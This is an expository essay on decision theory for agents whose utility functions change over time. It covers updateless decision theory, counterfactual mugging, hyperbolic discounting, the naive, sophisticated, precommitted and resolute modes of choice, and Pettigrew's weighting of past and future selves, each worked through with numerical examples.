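# How to bind a decision procedure when an agent's utility function may change

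## Why an earlier plan and a later utility function can conflict

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will bring about. On the standard account, the agent has a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, and should pick the option with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines an option's expected utility as the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The standard account usually treats the utility function as fixed, but people change their tastes and politics, committees change their priorities, and an agent that can rewrite itself might change its values on purpose. A plan can therefore remain in place after the values it was based on have changed. Economists, philosophers, bargaining theorists and more recent writers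 on "updateless" choice have all worked on what an agent should do in this situation.

Most of the difficulty appears in a simple case where an agent at time 0 expects to choose between A and B at time 1, and expects its utility function to change before then.

| | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier utilities (time 0) | 10 | 4 |
| Later utilities (time 1) | 3 | 8 |

The earlier self is the agent before its utility function changes, and the later self is the agent after. The earlier self plans to take A, but when the choice arrives, the later self prefers B, even though neither is mistaken about the facts.

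A policy is a rule that fixes in advance which action the agent takes after each thing it might observe. An agent's planning has dynamic consistency if the plan it judges best at the start is still the one it judges best at every later point the plan reaches. The A/B agent's planning lacks this property, which can leave it worse off by both its earlier and later utilities. Suppose A needs preparation at time 0, and preparing lowers utility by one unit on either self's scale. The earlier self prepares, but the later self takes B anyway, so the agent ends up with 4 − 1 = 3 by its earlier utilities and 8 − 1 = 7 by its later ones. Both selves would prefer that the agent had skipped the preparation and taken B, which would have given it 4 and 8.

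### What can change between the two times

An agent might plan one thing at time 0 and want another at time 1 because it has learned something, is closer to a reward, values different things, or has thought of a possibility that had never occurred to it. Not all of these are changes of utility function, and they need different treatment even though they can look the same from outside.

In the first case, the agent learns something before it acts. Let A be a day at the coast and B a day at a museum. The coast is worth 10 in dry weather and 3 in rain, the museum is worth 4 in dry weather and 8 in rain, and the chance of rain is 20%. Without a forecast, A is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6 and B is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.8, so the agent prefers the coast. If it wakes to rain, it goes to the museum. Its earlier self would have chosen the same policy, "coast if dry, museum if wet", because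 that is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6, more than either fixed choice.

The reason this works so smoothly is that the expected utility of a policy splits into separate pieces, one for each observation:

$$E[u \mid \pi] = \sum_{o} P(o)\, E[u \mid o, \pi(o)]$$

Here π is the policy, *o* is an observation and π(*o*) is the action that the policy assigns to it. Each piece of the sum contains only the action for its own observation, so the agent can maximize the sum by maximizing each piece separately. It would do the same if it looked out of the window before deciding, so planning in advance and deciding on the day lead to the same actions. The split is valid only if neither the chance of seeing *o* nor what follows it depends on what the agent would have done after seeing something else, which is a safe assumption for weather.

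An agent can also break a plan because a reward has gotten closer, even if it has learned nothing and its formula for valuing rewards hasn't changed. Suppose an agent values a sum of money by dividing it by one plus the delay in weeks. Offered $100 now or $150 in a week, it compares 100 with 75 and takes the $100. Offered the same pair ten weeks ahead, it compares 100/11, about 9.1, with 150/12, which is 12.5, and plans to wait. Ten weeks later, it breaks the plan. Economists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting. A known fix is for the agent to cut a reward's value by a constant proportion for each week of delay. It then always compares 100 with 150 times the fraction of value left after one week, however far away the rewards are, so it keeps its plan.

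An agent may also think of something new, such as an option C that no one had considered at time 0. A policy includes no action for an observation that the planner could not imagine. For this reason, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) say in *Embedded Agency* that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations.

That leaves the change in the A/B case, where the utility function itself is different. The agent knows at time 0 everything about A and B that it will know at time 1, including how it will then feel about them. Pettigrew (2014), in *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, notes that if you know your utilities will change, standard decision theory gives no advice on which of them to use now. This is because the theory, as traditionally read, consists of consistency conditions on an agent's preferences and a proof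 that an agent whose preferences meet them behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. A ranking with A at 10 and B at 4 meets those conditions, as does one with A at 3 and B at 8, but the conditions do not relate the two rankings to each other.

Pettigrew's examples make it harder to believe that an agent should simply use the values it has now. Suppose you love Disney's water parks and can pay £100 to join a 20-year waiting list for the best one yet, but you know that you will have gone off water parks by then. Joining seems silly, whatever you feel today. Now suppose you can fix today the immigration policy your country will have in 20 years, and you expect your own opinions to drift from liberal to illiberal by then. Pettigrew thinks you should go by your present opinions in this case, because you regard the future ones as wrong and not merely different. In a third case, a friendship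 will come to matter more to you than a dream job abroad, and he finds that both sets of values count. He goes on to propose a rule that gives present and future values different roles depending on what kind of value they are. Any of these verdicts can be disputed, but it is hard to get all three from either "always use the current utility function" or "always use the later one".

Witsenhausen (1974) raised the problem earlier, in *On The Uncertainty of Future Preferences*, coming to it from control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time. He imagined a policy review committee that meets in every period *t*, with beliefs and a utility function that may differ from those of the previous meeting. His example was American energy policy, which people in 1973 no longer judged by the criteria of 1953. At each meeting, the committee can rank the available policies by its current expected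 utility, but across meetings, he wrote, "it is not clear what optimization means". He remarked that all the difficulties would persist even if the committee's prior beliefs stayed constant. The committee's view of the proper discount rate can also be part of its utility function, so a committee that decides to care more about the far future has changed its utility function, whereas the impatient agent with the $100 has not.

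Witsenhausen explains that adding the earlier and later selves' utilities gives a total that means little, because the zero point and scale of a utility function are arbitrary. Doubling every number leaves all of the agent's choices unchanged. In the A/B case, A wins 13 to 12 if the figures are added as they stand, but B wins 20 to 16 if the later self's figures are doubled first. Before the sum can mean anything, somebody has to decide how large a unit of later utility is compared with a unit of earlier utility, and neither self's preferences contain that information.

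Witsenhausen thought that, in practice, decision makers probably assume at each meeting that their current opinion is final, optimise, act, and do the same next time. He called this procedure assumed permanence. It is very convenient because nobody has to model how opinions evolve. But it repeats the wasted preparation for A on a larger scale, because it leads to early commitments that are costly to reverse once opinion has moved. He also noticed that planners sometimes reject the "optimal" plan for one that is worse by their present preferences but leaves more room to adjust, and he read this as an intuitive recognition of the problem.

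A policy that conditions on observations worked in the weather case, where one utility function ranked the policies throughout. The agent can write such a policy here too, "take whichever option I then prefer", but its earlier and later utility functions disagree about whether this is better than "take A regardless". The earlier function assigns 4 to following the later preference and 10 to taking A, while the later function assigns them 8 and 3. The agent therefore still has no agreed scale on which to rank the two policies.

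### Counterfactual mugging and updateless choice

One body of work exists to remove conflicts between what an agent would plan and what it later does. It starts from a puzzle that Nesov posed in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) and that Demski, Hsia and Rapoport retell with smaller sums in *Understanding Trust* (2025). Omega, a being that predicts the agent perfectly, flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. The agent knows all this. The coin lands heads, and Omega asks for the money.

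Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

$$0.5 \times 100 - 0.5 \times 10 = 45$$

dollars, against nothing for a policy of refusing. Once the agent has seen heads, paying is worth −$10 and refusing is worth $0. Demski and colleagues note that the two most popular theories both recommend refusing at that point: causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about, and evidential decision theory, which counts what the act is evidence for. An agent following either would have been glad to commit itself beforehand and, with no commitment in place, keeps its $10.

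The agent's utility function is the same throughout, since the agent wants dollars both before and after the toss. It has only learned how a coin landed, and this kind of change caused no conflict in the weather example. Here, however, the assumption behind the split sum fails, because what the agent receives on tails depends on what it would do on heads. The piece of the sum for tails therefore contains the action for heads, and the agent can no longer maximise each piece separately.

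The assumption can also fail because the policy affects which observations the agent makes. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe a researcher who can read the source code of an automated trading agent and predict it perfectly. The researcher has a virus that will crash the market and cost the agent at least $150 million unless the agent wires the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher will release the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is released, paying saves the agent at least $50 million, but if the agent's policy is to refuse, the researcher will predict this and not release the virus.

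Nesov's version uses $100 and $10,000 instead of $10 and $100. He points out that an agent who knew of the game in advance could protect the plan by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it failed to pay Omega. He then rules out the contract by having the agent learn of the game only after the coin has landed, so only the agent's own way of deciding can make it pay.

An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) follows the policy that is best by its prior beliefs, the ones it held before conditioning on its observations. Wei Dai proposed the original version in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The agent still uses evidence, as one of Dai's examples shows. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and the agent predicts the colour of each ball as it is drawn. Its score rises with the probability it gave to the actual colour. The best policy is to give red a probability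 equal to the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is one half at first and four ninths after one red ball. The agent never revises its prior, yet its predictions match those of an agent that does. Its observations determine which action the policy prescribes, but the agent still counts the branches they rule out when it evaluates policies.

Choosing policies is not enough by itself to get this result. Suppose an agent compares whole policies after conditioning on the coin having landed heads. Every policy that pays on heads is then worth −$10 and every policy that refuses is worth $0, so the agent refuses. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes the general point that to act as it would ideally have precommitted to act, an agent must both choose a decision rule instead of a single decision and stop conditioning on its observations.

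Nesov's readers were divided over whether to pay. One objected that the coin has already landed and the game will not recur, so paying gains nothing. Others replied that if you want to be the sort of person who pays, you have to pay when the occasion arises. Both sides calculate the payoffs correctly, but they disagree about whether a theory of rational choice should assess the act, given the agent's current situation, or the rule that produced it. An agent can consistently take either side, though only one that assesses the rule will carry out its own plan without outside help.

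Another reader raised a more technical worry about No-mega, who pays $100 to exactly those agents that would refuse Omega. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, being a payer is worth 45(1 − *p*) and being a refuser is worth 100*p*, so paying is the better policy only when *p* is below 9/29, or about 31%. This does not refute the updateless answer to the original puzzle, where the agent knows it is dealing with Omega, but it shows how much updateless decisions depend on the prior. An updateless agent with a bad prior will faithfully carry out a bad policy. The case for paying does not depend on perfect prediction. If Omega is right with probability *q* whichever way the agent is disposed, paying is still the better policy at any *q* above 0.55.

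### One action at a time, or the whole policy

Dai's first version, now called UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time. In the notation of Demski and colleagues, with *p* now standing for the prior, *u* for utility and π* for the agent's actual policy, the agent that observes *o* picks the action

$$\pi^*(o) = \arg\max_{a} E_p\left(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\right)$$

The agent judges each action by the utility it would expect, under its prior, from taking that action on seeing *o*. This is enough for counterfactual mugging, where only one observation calls for a decision, but it can fail when the agent has to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent must press a red or a green button, has its memory of the press erased, is told that this is now the second time, and must press again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing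 for a mixture. If the agent thinks its other press is red with probability *r*, its expected payoff in dollars is 5*r* for red and 10(1 − *r*) for green, so it presses red when *r* is above two thirds. If it presses red both times, each press is the best response to the other, but the agent gets $5 less than it would by pressing green twice.

Dai had assumed that the best overall policy would fall out of choosing each action well, given that the algorithm takes account of how its different instances are correlated. When he found a counterexample he changed the rule. UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy at once:

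$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} E_p\left(u \mid \pi^* = \pi\right)$$

and then acts on whatever entry the policy has for the observation at hand. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets the procedure out as an algorithm. Before it receives any input, it computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs. It keeps the best mapping, and from then on it only looks up answers. For the two buttons, that means comparing four complete policies and finding that green twice is worth the most.

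UDT 1.1 requires an enormous amount of computation. In *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) counts the policies available to an agent that receives one of several observations at each step and then acts, and the number grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps. With two possible observations, two possible actions and ten steps, the agent might have to act at any of 1,023 points, so it has 2^1023 possible policies, a number 308 digits long. Diffractor adds that an agent at the start of time may not be very clever and may not foresee everything, which is a reason to be uneasy about letting it settle the whole future. UDT 1.1 is better read as a definition of what the agent is aiming at than as a program anyone could run.

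For the A/B agent, though, the larger limitation is that UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 both hold the utility function fixed. Dai has the programmer code it into the algorithm at the outset, McAllister's sum has a single *U*, and both formulas above have a single *u*. Diffractor pictures the agent in its various possible situations as players in one very large game, who can act as a team because they all have the same utility function. If they updated on their observations, each would care only about its own branch, as if they had different utility functions. Not updating removes that kind of disagreement, because it comes only from the observations.

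The disagreement between A and B comes instead from the change in utility function. The two selves can have the same prior and observations, and both be updateless, yet still disagree. UDT 1.1 returns A with the earlier utilities (10 against 4) and B with the later ones (8 against 3). An agent that reruns the calculation at time 1 with its new utility function will therefore take B, even though it hasn't updated its beliefs. To take A, it must either calculate with utilities it no longer accepts or be made to carry out the earlier result without recalculating.

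## Choosing how an earlier plan binds later choices

The A/B agent will end up with A only if something binds its later choice by making its later self carry out the earlier plan. The binding can come from an outside device or from the agent's own rule of choice. Economists and philosophers distinguish four modes of choice, which differ in whether the agent foresees its change of mind and how it responds.

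We can compare them by giving the agent two more options at time 0. It can take a safe option C, which is worth 6 by its earlier utilities and leaves no choice at time 1. It can also use a device that forces it to take A at time 1, but doing so lowers utility by one unit on either self's scale. If it does neither, the choice between A and B stays open.

A naive agent leaves the choice open because it expects to take A, but at time 1 it takes B, which is worth only 4 to the earlier self. A sophisticated agent predicts that an open choice will lead to B, so it compares 4 with 6 and takes C. A precommitted agent makes the same prediction but uses the device, and gets 10 − 1 = 9. A resolute agent leaves the choice open, like the naive agent, but then takes A because that was the plan, and gets 10 without the device.

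| Mode | What the agent does at time 0 | Outcome | Earlier utility | Later utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Leaves the choice open, expecting A | B | 4 | 8 |
| Sophisticated, without a device | Takes the safe option | C | 6 | Not yet specified |
| Precommitted | Buys the device | A, less the cost | 9 | 2 |
| Resolute | Leaves the choice open, intending A | A | 10 | 3 |

A sophisticated agent precommits when it can get a binding device by giving up little enough. Here it would give up anything under 4 units, because A minus that loss has to be worth more than C. Resolute choice is best and naive choice is worst by the earlier utilities, but the later self would rather the agent had been naive.

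### Where the four modes come from

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, described every mode except the resolute one. He imagined a person spreading a fixed stock of consumption over a period of length *T*, with no risk. At date τ the person ranks plans by

$$\Phi_\tau = \int_0^T \lambda(t-\tau)\, u[c(t), t]\, dt$$

where *c*(*t*) is consumption at date *t*, *u* is the utility it gives at that date, and λ is a weight that depends on how far away the date is. As τ advances, these weights change, so the person may get a different answer on solving the problem again. Strotz proved that the original plan survives only if the person discounts at a constant rate, the fix that already worked for the agent offered $100 or $150.

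Strotz called someone who discounts non-exponentially, and doesn't notice that this will lead them to abandon their plans, a "spendthrift". Someone who does notice can precommit, or can follow a strategy of "consistent planning" by choosing the best plan among those they will actually follow. Strotz gave everyday examples of precommitment. People joined Christmas Clubs, savings schemes that paid poor returns, and he took his own academic salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. He thought people would precommit more if they were surer of their future tastes and opportunities.

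His view rules out resolute choice. Obeying a plan just because it was optimal at an earlier date is "not rational", he wrote, if it is not optimal now. On his view, it is rational for a man to tie his hands today and will be just as rational for him to try to get loose tomorrow, so only an outside device can bind him.

In *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976), Hammond applied the contrast between naive and sophisticated choice to changes of taste in general. His potential addict most wants to try a drug and then stop, would next prefer never to try it, and least wants to become addicted. Once he has tried the drug, he prefers to keep taking it. He becomes an addict if he is naive but never starts if he is sophisticated. Stopping corresponds to A, addiction to B and abstaining to C. Naive and sophisticated choice can also lead to the same result. *Changing Tastes and Effective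 Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives conditions under which naive and sophisticated consumers of a single good settle on the same plan, one that a consumer with unchanging tastes could also have chosen.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, considered a different reason an agent might abandon its plans. Some agents do not rank gambles by expected utility, and critics had argued that such agents must keep abandoning their plans. The critics assumed that an agent partway through a plan judges the remaining options as though nothing had come before. Machina replied that the risks an agent has already run can still matter to it. In his example, a mother with one treat and two children would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either child. Once the coin has landed, the losing child asks for another toss, and the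 mother refuses because that child has already had a fair chance. Her later preference agrees with her plan, so she needs neither a device nor willpower to keep to it. This works because her later preferences derive from her earlier ones together with what has happened since. The A/B agent's later utilities do not derive from its earlier ones in that way, so Machina's reply gives it no reason to stay with A.

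McClennen named and defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent treats its plan as settling what to do later, even when it would choose differently if it considered only the options then available. McClennen argued that this can be rational, largely because an agent that can rely on itself to follow through can adopt better plans.

### When the agent can predict its own change

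In Strotz's model the discount function keeps its shape and only slides forward. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, let the function itself change with the agent's age, as it would in a person who grows more patient over the years. At step *k* the agent multiplies a reward due at step *t* by a weight, written $d_t^k$. They prove that the agent will keep to its plans in every possible environment if and only if, for each *k*, there is a single number $\alpha_k$ such that

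$$d_t^k = \alpha_k\, d_t^1 \quad \text{for all } t \ge k$$

The agent may come to care more or less about its remaining future as a whole, because this multiplies every weight by the same positive number and so changes no choices. But it must keep the importance of each future step fixed relative to the others. Otherwise, there will be some pair of rewards, arriving at different steps, that it ranks one way at first and the other way later.

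An agent that ignores everything after a fixed date passes this test, but one that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead fails it. Lattimore and Hutter show how badly the second agent can do. Suppose it can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 at step one, 2/3 at step two, 3/4 at step three and so on. If it weighs the present step and the next one equally and ignores later steps, it always prefers to wait one more step, so it waits forever and receives nothing. An agent that discounts rewards by 10% a step would collect at step three.

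Small inconsistencies do less damage. Lattimore and Hutter show that the first self's loss from later changes of plan is limited to roughly the sum of the differences between the weights the agent uses at different times. Rounding errors in a consistent discount function therefore can't cause a large loss. When the weights change a lot, the limit is high, and Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which the loss comes close to it.

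These results are about when rewards arrive, so they cover only some changes of utility function. But the A/B agent has trouble for a similar reason. A change of utility function preserves all of an agent's choices only if it changes nothing but the zero point or unit, and no such change turns 10 and 4 into 3 and 8.

For an agent that knows exactly how its weights will change, Lattimore and Hutter treat each time step as a separate player in a game. Each player chooses only that step's action, but ranks the whole sequence of rewards by that step's weights. In their example, the first player can immediately take an option it values at 8, or let the second player choose between two others. The first player values those two at 9 and 5, while the second values them at 6 and 9 respectively. The second player would pick the one that the first values at 5, so the first player takes the 8. This is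 sophisticated choice again, with the options worth 9, 5 and 8 to the first player in the places of A, B and C.

The general solution is an equilibrium, a policy from which no single self would want to depart given what the others will do. Lattimore and Hutter prove that one always exists under their assumptions, even when the sequence of selves never ends. There may be more than one, as with the agent that kept putting off cashing in. The present self prefers to wait if its next self will cash in, but if its next self will wait, it sees no reward within its horizon and cashes in now. "Cash in at odd steps" and "cash in at even steps" are therefore both equilibria, and they yield rewards of 1/2 and 2/3 respectively. The first self can choose between them because it moves first, but Lattimore and Hutter call the general question of how players would settle on an equilibrium "surprisingly understudied"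 and see this as another reason to use consistent discount functions.

Foresight can also make an agent worse off. Suppose a bottle of wine will give its owner 4, 6, 10 or 16 units of pleasure if she opens it in the first, second, third or fourth week, and she always counts later pleasure at half its value. If she is naive, she waits through the first two weeks because she plans to get the 16, which counts as 8, but in the third week she gives in and takes the 10. If she is sophisticated, she knows that she would give in during the third week. Seen from the second week, that 10 counts as 5, so she would open the bottle then for 6. Seen from the first week, the 6 counts as 3, so she opens it immediately for 4. *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) cites a result of this kind by O'Donoghue and Rabin, and argues that it may not be meaningful to call one type of agent better than another, because there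 is no common standard for comparing them.

Consistent planning has a more serious problem. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, notes that under hyperbolic discounting there is another plan that all of a person's present and future selves would prefer to the consistent one. The selves miss out on it because they can't rely on one another to carry it out.

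### Acting as if one were bound

The agent's way of choosing may be sound, and the agent may only lack a way to bind its later choices. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, examines a defence of this kind that Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne offered for ordinary decision theory. In their central case, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, at increasing speed, so that he finishes in two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she accepts infinitely many, she loses her place in Eden, which is worth 10 units to her.

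Whatever Eve does about the other pieces, accepting this one makes her slightly better off, so she accepts them all and gets 1 − 10 = −9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* uses the term "dynamic choice problem" for cases like this, in which each choice seems fine on its own but the series turns out badly. Eve's utility function never changes. If she could bind herself in advance to stop after, say, a hundred pieces, she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

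Arntzenius and his co-authors concluded that the case shows the value of being able to bind oneself and does not count against the theory that Eve follows. Meacham disagrees, arguing that giving Eve a way to bind herself puts her in a different decision problem, and that doing well in that problem does not excuse disaster in the original. He would excuse a theory if no rule of choice could avoid the disaster without binding, but he shows that some rules can.

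Meacham also points out that the ability to bind oneself can mean two things. An agent may have extra options, each leading directly to the outcome of some plan, or it may have the resolve to do whatever it planned. The A/B agent's device is an extra option. Resolve alone doesn't help an agent that follows ordinary decision theory, because such an agent can carry out a plan only if every step follows the theory. A resolute agent therefore also needs a different decision rule.

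The rule that Meacham constructs ranks comprehensive strategies. A comprehensive strategy, abbreviated *CS*, assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. Its "cohesive expected utility" is

$$\mathrm{CoEU}(CS) = \sum_i ic(w_i : CS)\cdot iu(w_i)$$

Here each $w_i$ is a way the world might be, *ic* gives the agent's initial credences (degrees of belief), and *iu* gives its initial utilities. The colon can be read causally or evidentially. The agent finds the strategy with the highest score and does what that strategy prescribes for the problem at hand. Like UDT 1.1, this rule ranks whole policies by a prior and still lets the agent respond to what it has learned. The agent doesn't need to have made a plan beforehand, because the rule has it do what it would have bound itself to do if it had been able to.

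For the A/B agent, this rule prescribes leaving the choice open and then taking A, which is worth 10 by its earlier utilities. But Meacham also gives a version that uses the agent's current utilities and its best estimate of its initial credences. At time 0, that version favours the same strategy, so the agent passes up both C and the device. At time 1, its current utilities are the new ones, so it takes B and ends up with 4 by its earlier utilities, as the naive agent did. Either version saves Eve, whose utilities stay the same, but only the version with initial utilities can hold the A/B agent to its plan.

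Several people asked Meacham why it is reasonable to act on initial credences instead of current ones. He answers that the objection is circular if "reasonable" just means maximising expected utility by one's current credences. He thinks we should judge a rule by whether its verdicts seem right, and he admits that some of his rule's verdicts do not. For example, suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but believes that she will start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under his rule she should go, even though she will probably drink once she is there.

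The resolute A/B agent runs the same risk if it might not follow through. If it will carry out A with probability *q* and otherwise take B, leaving the choice open is worth 10*q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 + 6*q* to the earlier self. This is better than C if *q* is above one third, but better than the device only if *q* is above five sixths.

Meacham describes someone who now cares only about the happiness of sentient beings but expects to care only about money later. She would like her later self to follow a strategy of promoting happiness, but under ordinary decision theory that self will collect money instead. Meacham doesn't count this against the theory, because the two selves want different things and he does not claim that an agent whose values change ought to be faithful to its old ones. His complaint is that the theory leads agents like Eve, whose utility function never changes, to do badly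 by that function.

### Why the later self might obey

At time 1, nothing external forces the resolute agent to follow its plan to take A. It now values A at 3 and B at 8, so it is unclear what reason it has to take A.

Defenders of resolute choice, such as McClennen and David Gauthier, point to the benefits of being an agent that keeps its plans. The philosopher Thoma illustrates the idea with a trip to a conference in a beautiful city. You have deadlines, so you rank going and working in the evenings first, staying at home second, and going but giving in to temptation last. You also expect to want to give in once you are there. If you stay at home for that reason, you do worse by both your present and your later standards, because even your tempted self prefers a working trip to no trip.

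The same thing happens in the A/B case if C is worth 2 by the later utilities. A is then better than C for both the earlier self (10 to 6) and the later self (3 to 2), but they get A only if the earlier self can rely on the later one. This looks like cooperation between people. In an example that goes back to Hume, two farmers whose crops ripen at different times both do better if each helps the other, and the one helped first has to return the help later.

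The force of this appeal depends on how much the later self values C. If C is worth 5 to the later self, it would have preferred a distrustful predecessor that took C, since the "cooperation" leaves it with 3. Thoma's traveller still sees some point in the conference, but someone whose values have changed more deeply might see none.

Even when C is worth only 2, the later self already has the benefit of the earlier self's trust by the time it has to act. The safe option is gone, and the later self loses 5 units by taking A instead of B. Keeping the plan might still be worthwhile if the later self has plans of its own for the future. Suppose being able to rely on itself is worth 4 units per plan, the difference between 10 and 6, and its successors will keep its plans only if it keeps this one. Two future plans would then gain it 8 units, more than the 5 it loses. But if the utility function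 changes only once, the successors will share the later self's values and mostly do what it wants anyway, so it gains little from a reputation for carrying out plans it disagrees with.

Thoma doubts that a later self owes it to an earlier one to follow its plan, however one thinks of these "time slices" of a person's life. If your past self counts as another person, it made the plan when you weren't there to consult. Similarly, if a neighbour harvests your field while you are asleep, it would be kind to return the favour, but neither fairness nor self-interest requires it. If your past self is really you, its resolution is your own, but you have changed your mind since, and people who change their minds may normally change their plans too. You also don't have to insist on helping a partner who no longer wants your help.

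Strotz had also treated the person over time as a series of individuals. He compared them to brothers who inherit control of an estate one after another, as each dies, and who each have their own ideas about who should benefit. The brother in charge could set up an irrevocable trust or favour the people he preferred while he still had the chance. Strotz did not consider that the next brother might respect his wishes voluntarily.

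One could reply that an agent's selves have reason enough to coordinate, because the agent will do badly overall if they ignore each other. Easwaran and Stern discuss a parallel argument about beliefs in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*. Philosophers often argue that a person's credences should fit together over time because the person suffers if they do not. But groups also suffer when their members' credences conflict, and this does not generally put the members under any rational pressure to agree. Easwaran and Stern conclude that rational pressure towards coherence over time exists in particular cases but not in general.

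The A/B agent's later self also has a reason to obey the earlier plan, even if it owes the earlier self nothing. Suppose the later self chooses updatelessly, following the policy that would have been best by its own utilities, given that the earlier self can predict it. If its policy is to take B whenever it is free to, the earlier self predicts this and buys the device, and the later self gets A minus the cost of the device, worth 2. If its policy is to take A when free, the earlier self leaves the choice open and the later self gets A for 3, which is better by its own utilities.

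If no device is for sale, the earlier self takes C when it expects the later self to disobey. So the later self should obey if C is worth less than 3 to it and disobey if C is worth more. But a naive earlier self, which doesn't foresee what the later self will do, leaves the choice open whatever the later self's policy is, so the later self can take B and get 8.

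## Deciding whose utilities rank the plans

A resolute agent carries out its plan, but being resolute doesn't determine which plan it makes. So far, the A/B agent has ranked plans by its earlier utilities, which are 10 for A and 4 for B. It could instead use the utilities it expects to have at time 1, which are 3 for A and 8 for B, or combine the two.

The case for the earlier utilities is that they are the only ones the agent has when it chooses. Schwarz takes this view in *Aggregating utility across time*. He thinks an agent should rank whole sequences of events by its preferences at the time of choice, and should treat its future self as it would treat a different agent. It may care what that self wants, as it may care what a friend wants, but if it doesn't, those wants are useful only for predicting what that self will do. On this view, someone who doesn't care about their own later boredom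 should join the 20-year waiting list for the water park, even though that seems odd.

The later utilities give the right answer about the water park, but an agent's later utilities can depend on what it chooses, and can rank the option it rejected above the one it chose. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise, the book will fall short of them, and she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, which the book would have met, and will wish she had.

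In another of his cases, ranking plans by the later utilities justifies a choice too easily. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. Waiting three months would remove that risk. But if she conceives now, she will probably come to love that child so much that she wouldn't swap it for any other. This hardly seems a good reason not to wait. Pettigrew reports a similar worry from Paul and Sunstein, that people may approve of having been nudged only because the nudge changed their values.

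### A person as a collective of selves

Pettigrew's own answer is to treat a person as a collective whose members are the person's past, present and future selves. In the terms of the University of Bristol's summary of the project, each self has a local utility function, and the person's global utility function is a weighted average of the local ones. The agent then picks the act *a* with the highest value of

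$$V(a) = \sum_s P^a(s) \sum_i \alpha_{s,i}\, U_{s,i}(a)$$

Here *s* is a way things might go, including how the agent's values might develop, and $P^a(s)$ is the agent's present credence in *s*, supposing it does *a*. $U_{s,i}$ is the utility function of the self at time *i*, and the weights $\alpha_{s,i}$ add up to one.

The formula averages the selves' utilities but uses only the present self's credences. Pettigrew defends this by comparing it with deciding for a group. He argues that no member can complain if you use your own credences after taking account of what you know about everyone else's, because they all want credences that fit the facts and you have done your best to form them. They could complain if you used only your own utilities, because there is no shared standard that your utilities are meant to meet.

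In the A/B case, let *w* be the weight on the earlier self and 1 − *w* the weight on the later one. Then

$$V(A) = 10w + 3(1-w) = 3 + 7w$$
$$V(B) = 4w + 8(1-w) = 8 - 4w$$

A wins when *w* is above 5/11, or about 45%. With equal weights, A wins narrowly, by 6.5 to 6.

Pettigrew thinks that rationality constrains the weights but does not fix them exactly. He describes the constraints in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a short account for general readers. The present self decides for the whole collective of selves until the next self takes over. It must give some weight to future selves because its decisions affect them, though it may give itself somewhat more. It may also owe something to past selves whose sacrifices put it where it is. Two agents who both have the A/B utilities could therefore reasonably choose differently.

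Averaging the two selves' utilities doesn't guarantee dynamic consistency. Suppose the agent always gives 60% of the weight to whichever self is present. At time 0, A is worth 7.2 and B is worth 5.6, so the agent plans to take A. At time 1, the earlier self's weight has dropped to 40%, which makes A worth 5.8 and B worth 6.4, so the agent breaks its plan and takes B. To avoid this, it has to keep using the weights it started with, or at least keep the earlier self's weight, *w*, on the same side of 5/11.

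Ranking plans by an average of the selves' utilities also requires the selves to act on that average, and they may prefer to act on their own utilities. *Allocation among multiple selves* (Liu, Friedman and Weidenholzer, 2025) models a planner that maximises a weighted average of two sub-selves' utilities but has to leave the spending to them. In one example, the impulsive self would spend 70% of the budget on a tempting good if it had full control, and the cool-headed self would spend 40%. The planner does best by giving the cool-headed self between 30% and 60% of the budget. Each self then spends its entire share on the good it prefers, to offset what the other buys, and neither gets the mix it wanted. These two selves act at the same time, so the result doesn't directly apply to selves that take turns.

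For this formula, Pettigrew also wants the agent to describe outcomes in enough detail to settle everything that any of its selves will ever care about. Otherwise the agent may rely partly on a belief that it considers unfounded. Suppose B may turn out well or badly, which the later self values at 10 and 0. The agent now thinks the two equally likely, but it expects to become 80% sure, without any new evidence, that B will turn out well. The later self's figure of 8 for B depends on that unfounded belief. If the agent instead uses the 10 and the 0 with its present credences, B is worth only 5 by the later utilities, and A wins whenever *w* is above one quarter.

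One weight for all of a self's values may be too crude. Pettigrew's earlier proposal, in *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, splits the utility of an outcome at time *t* into three parts:

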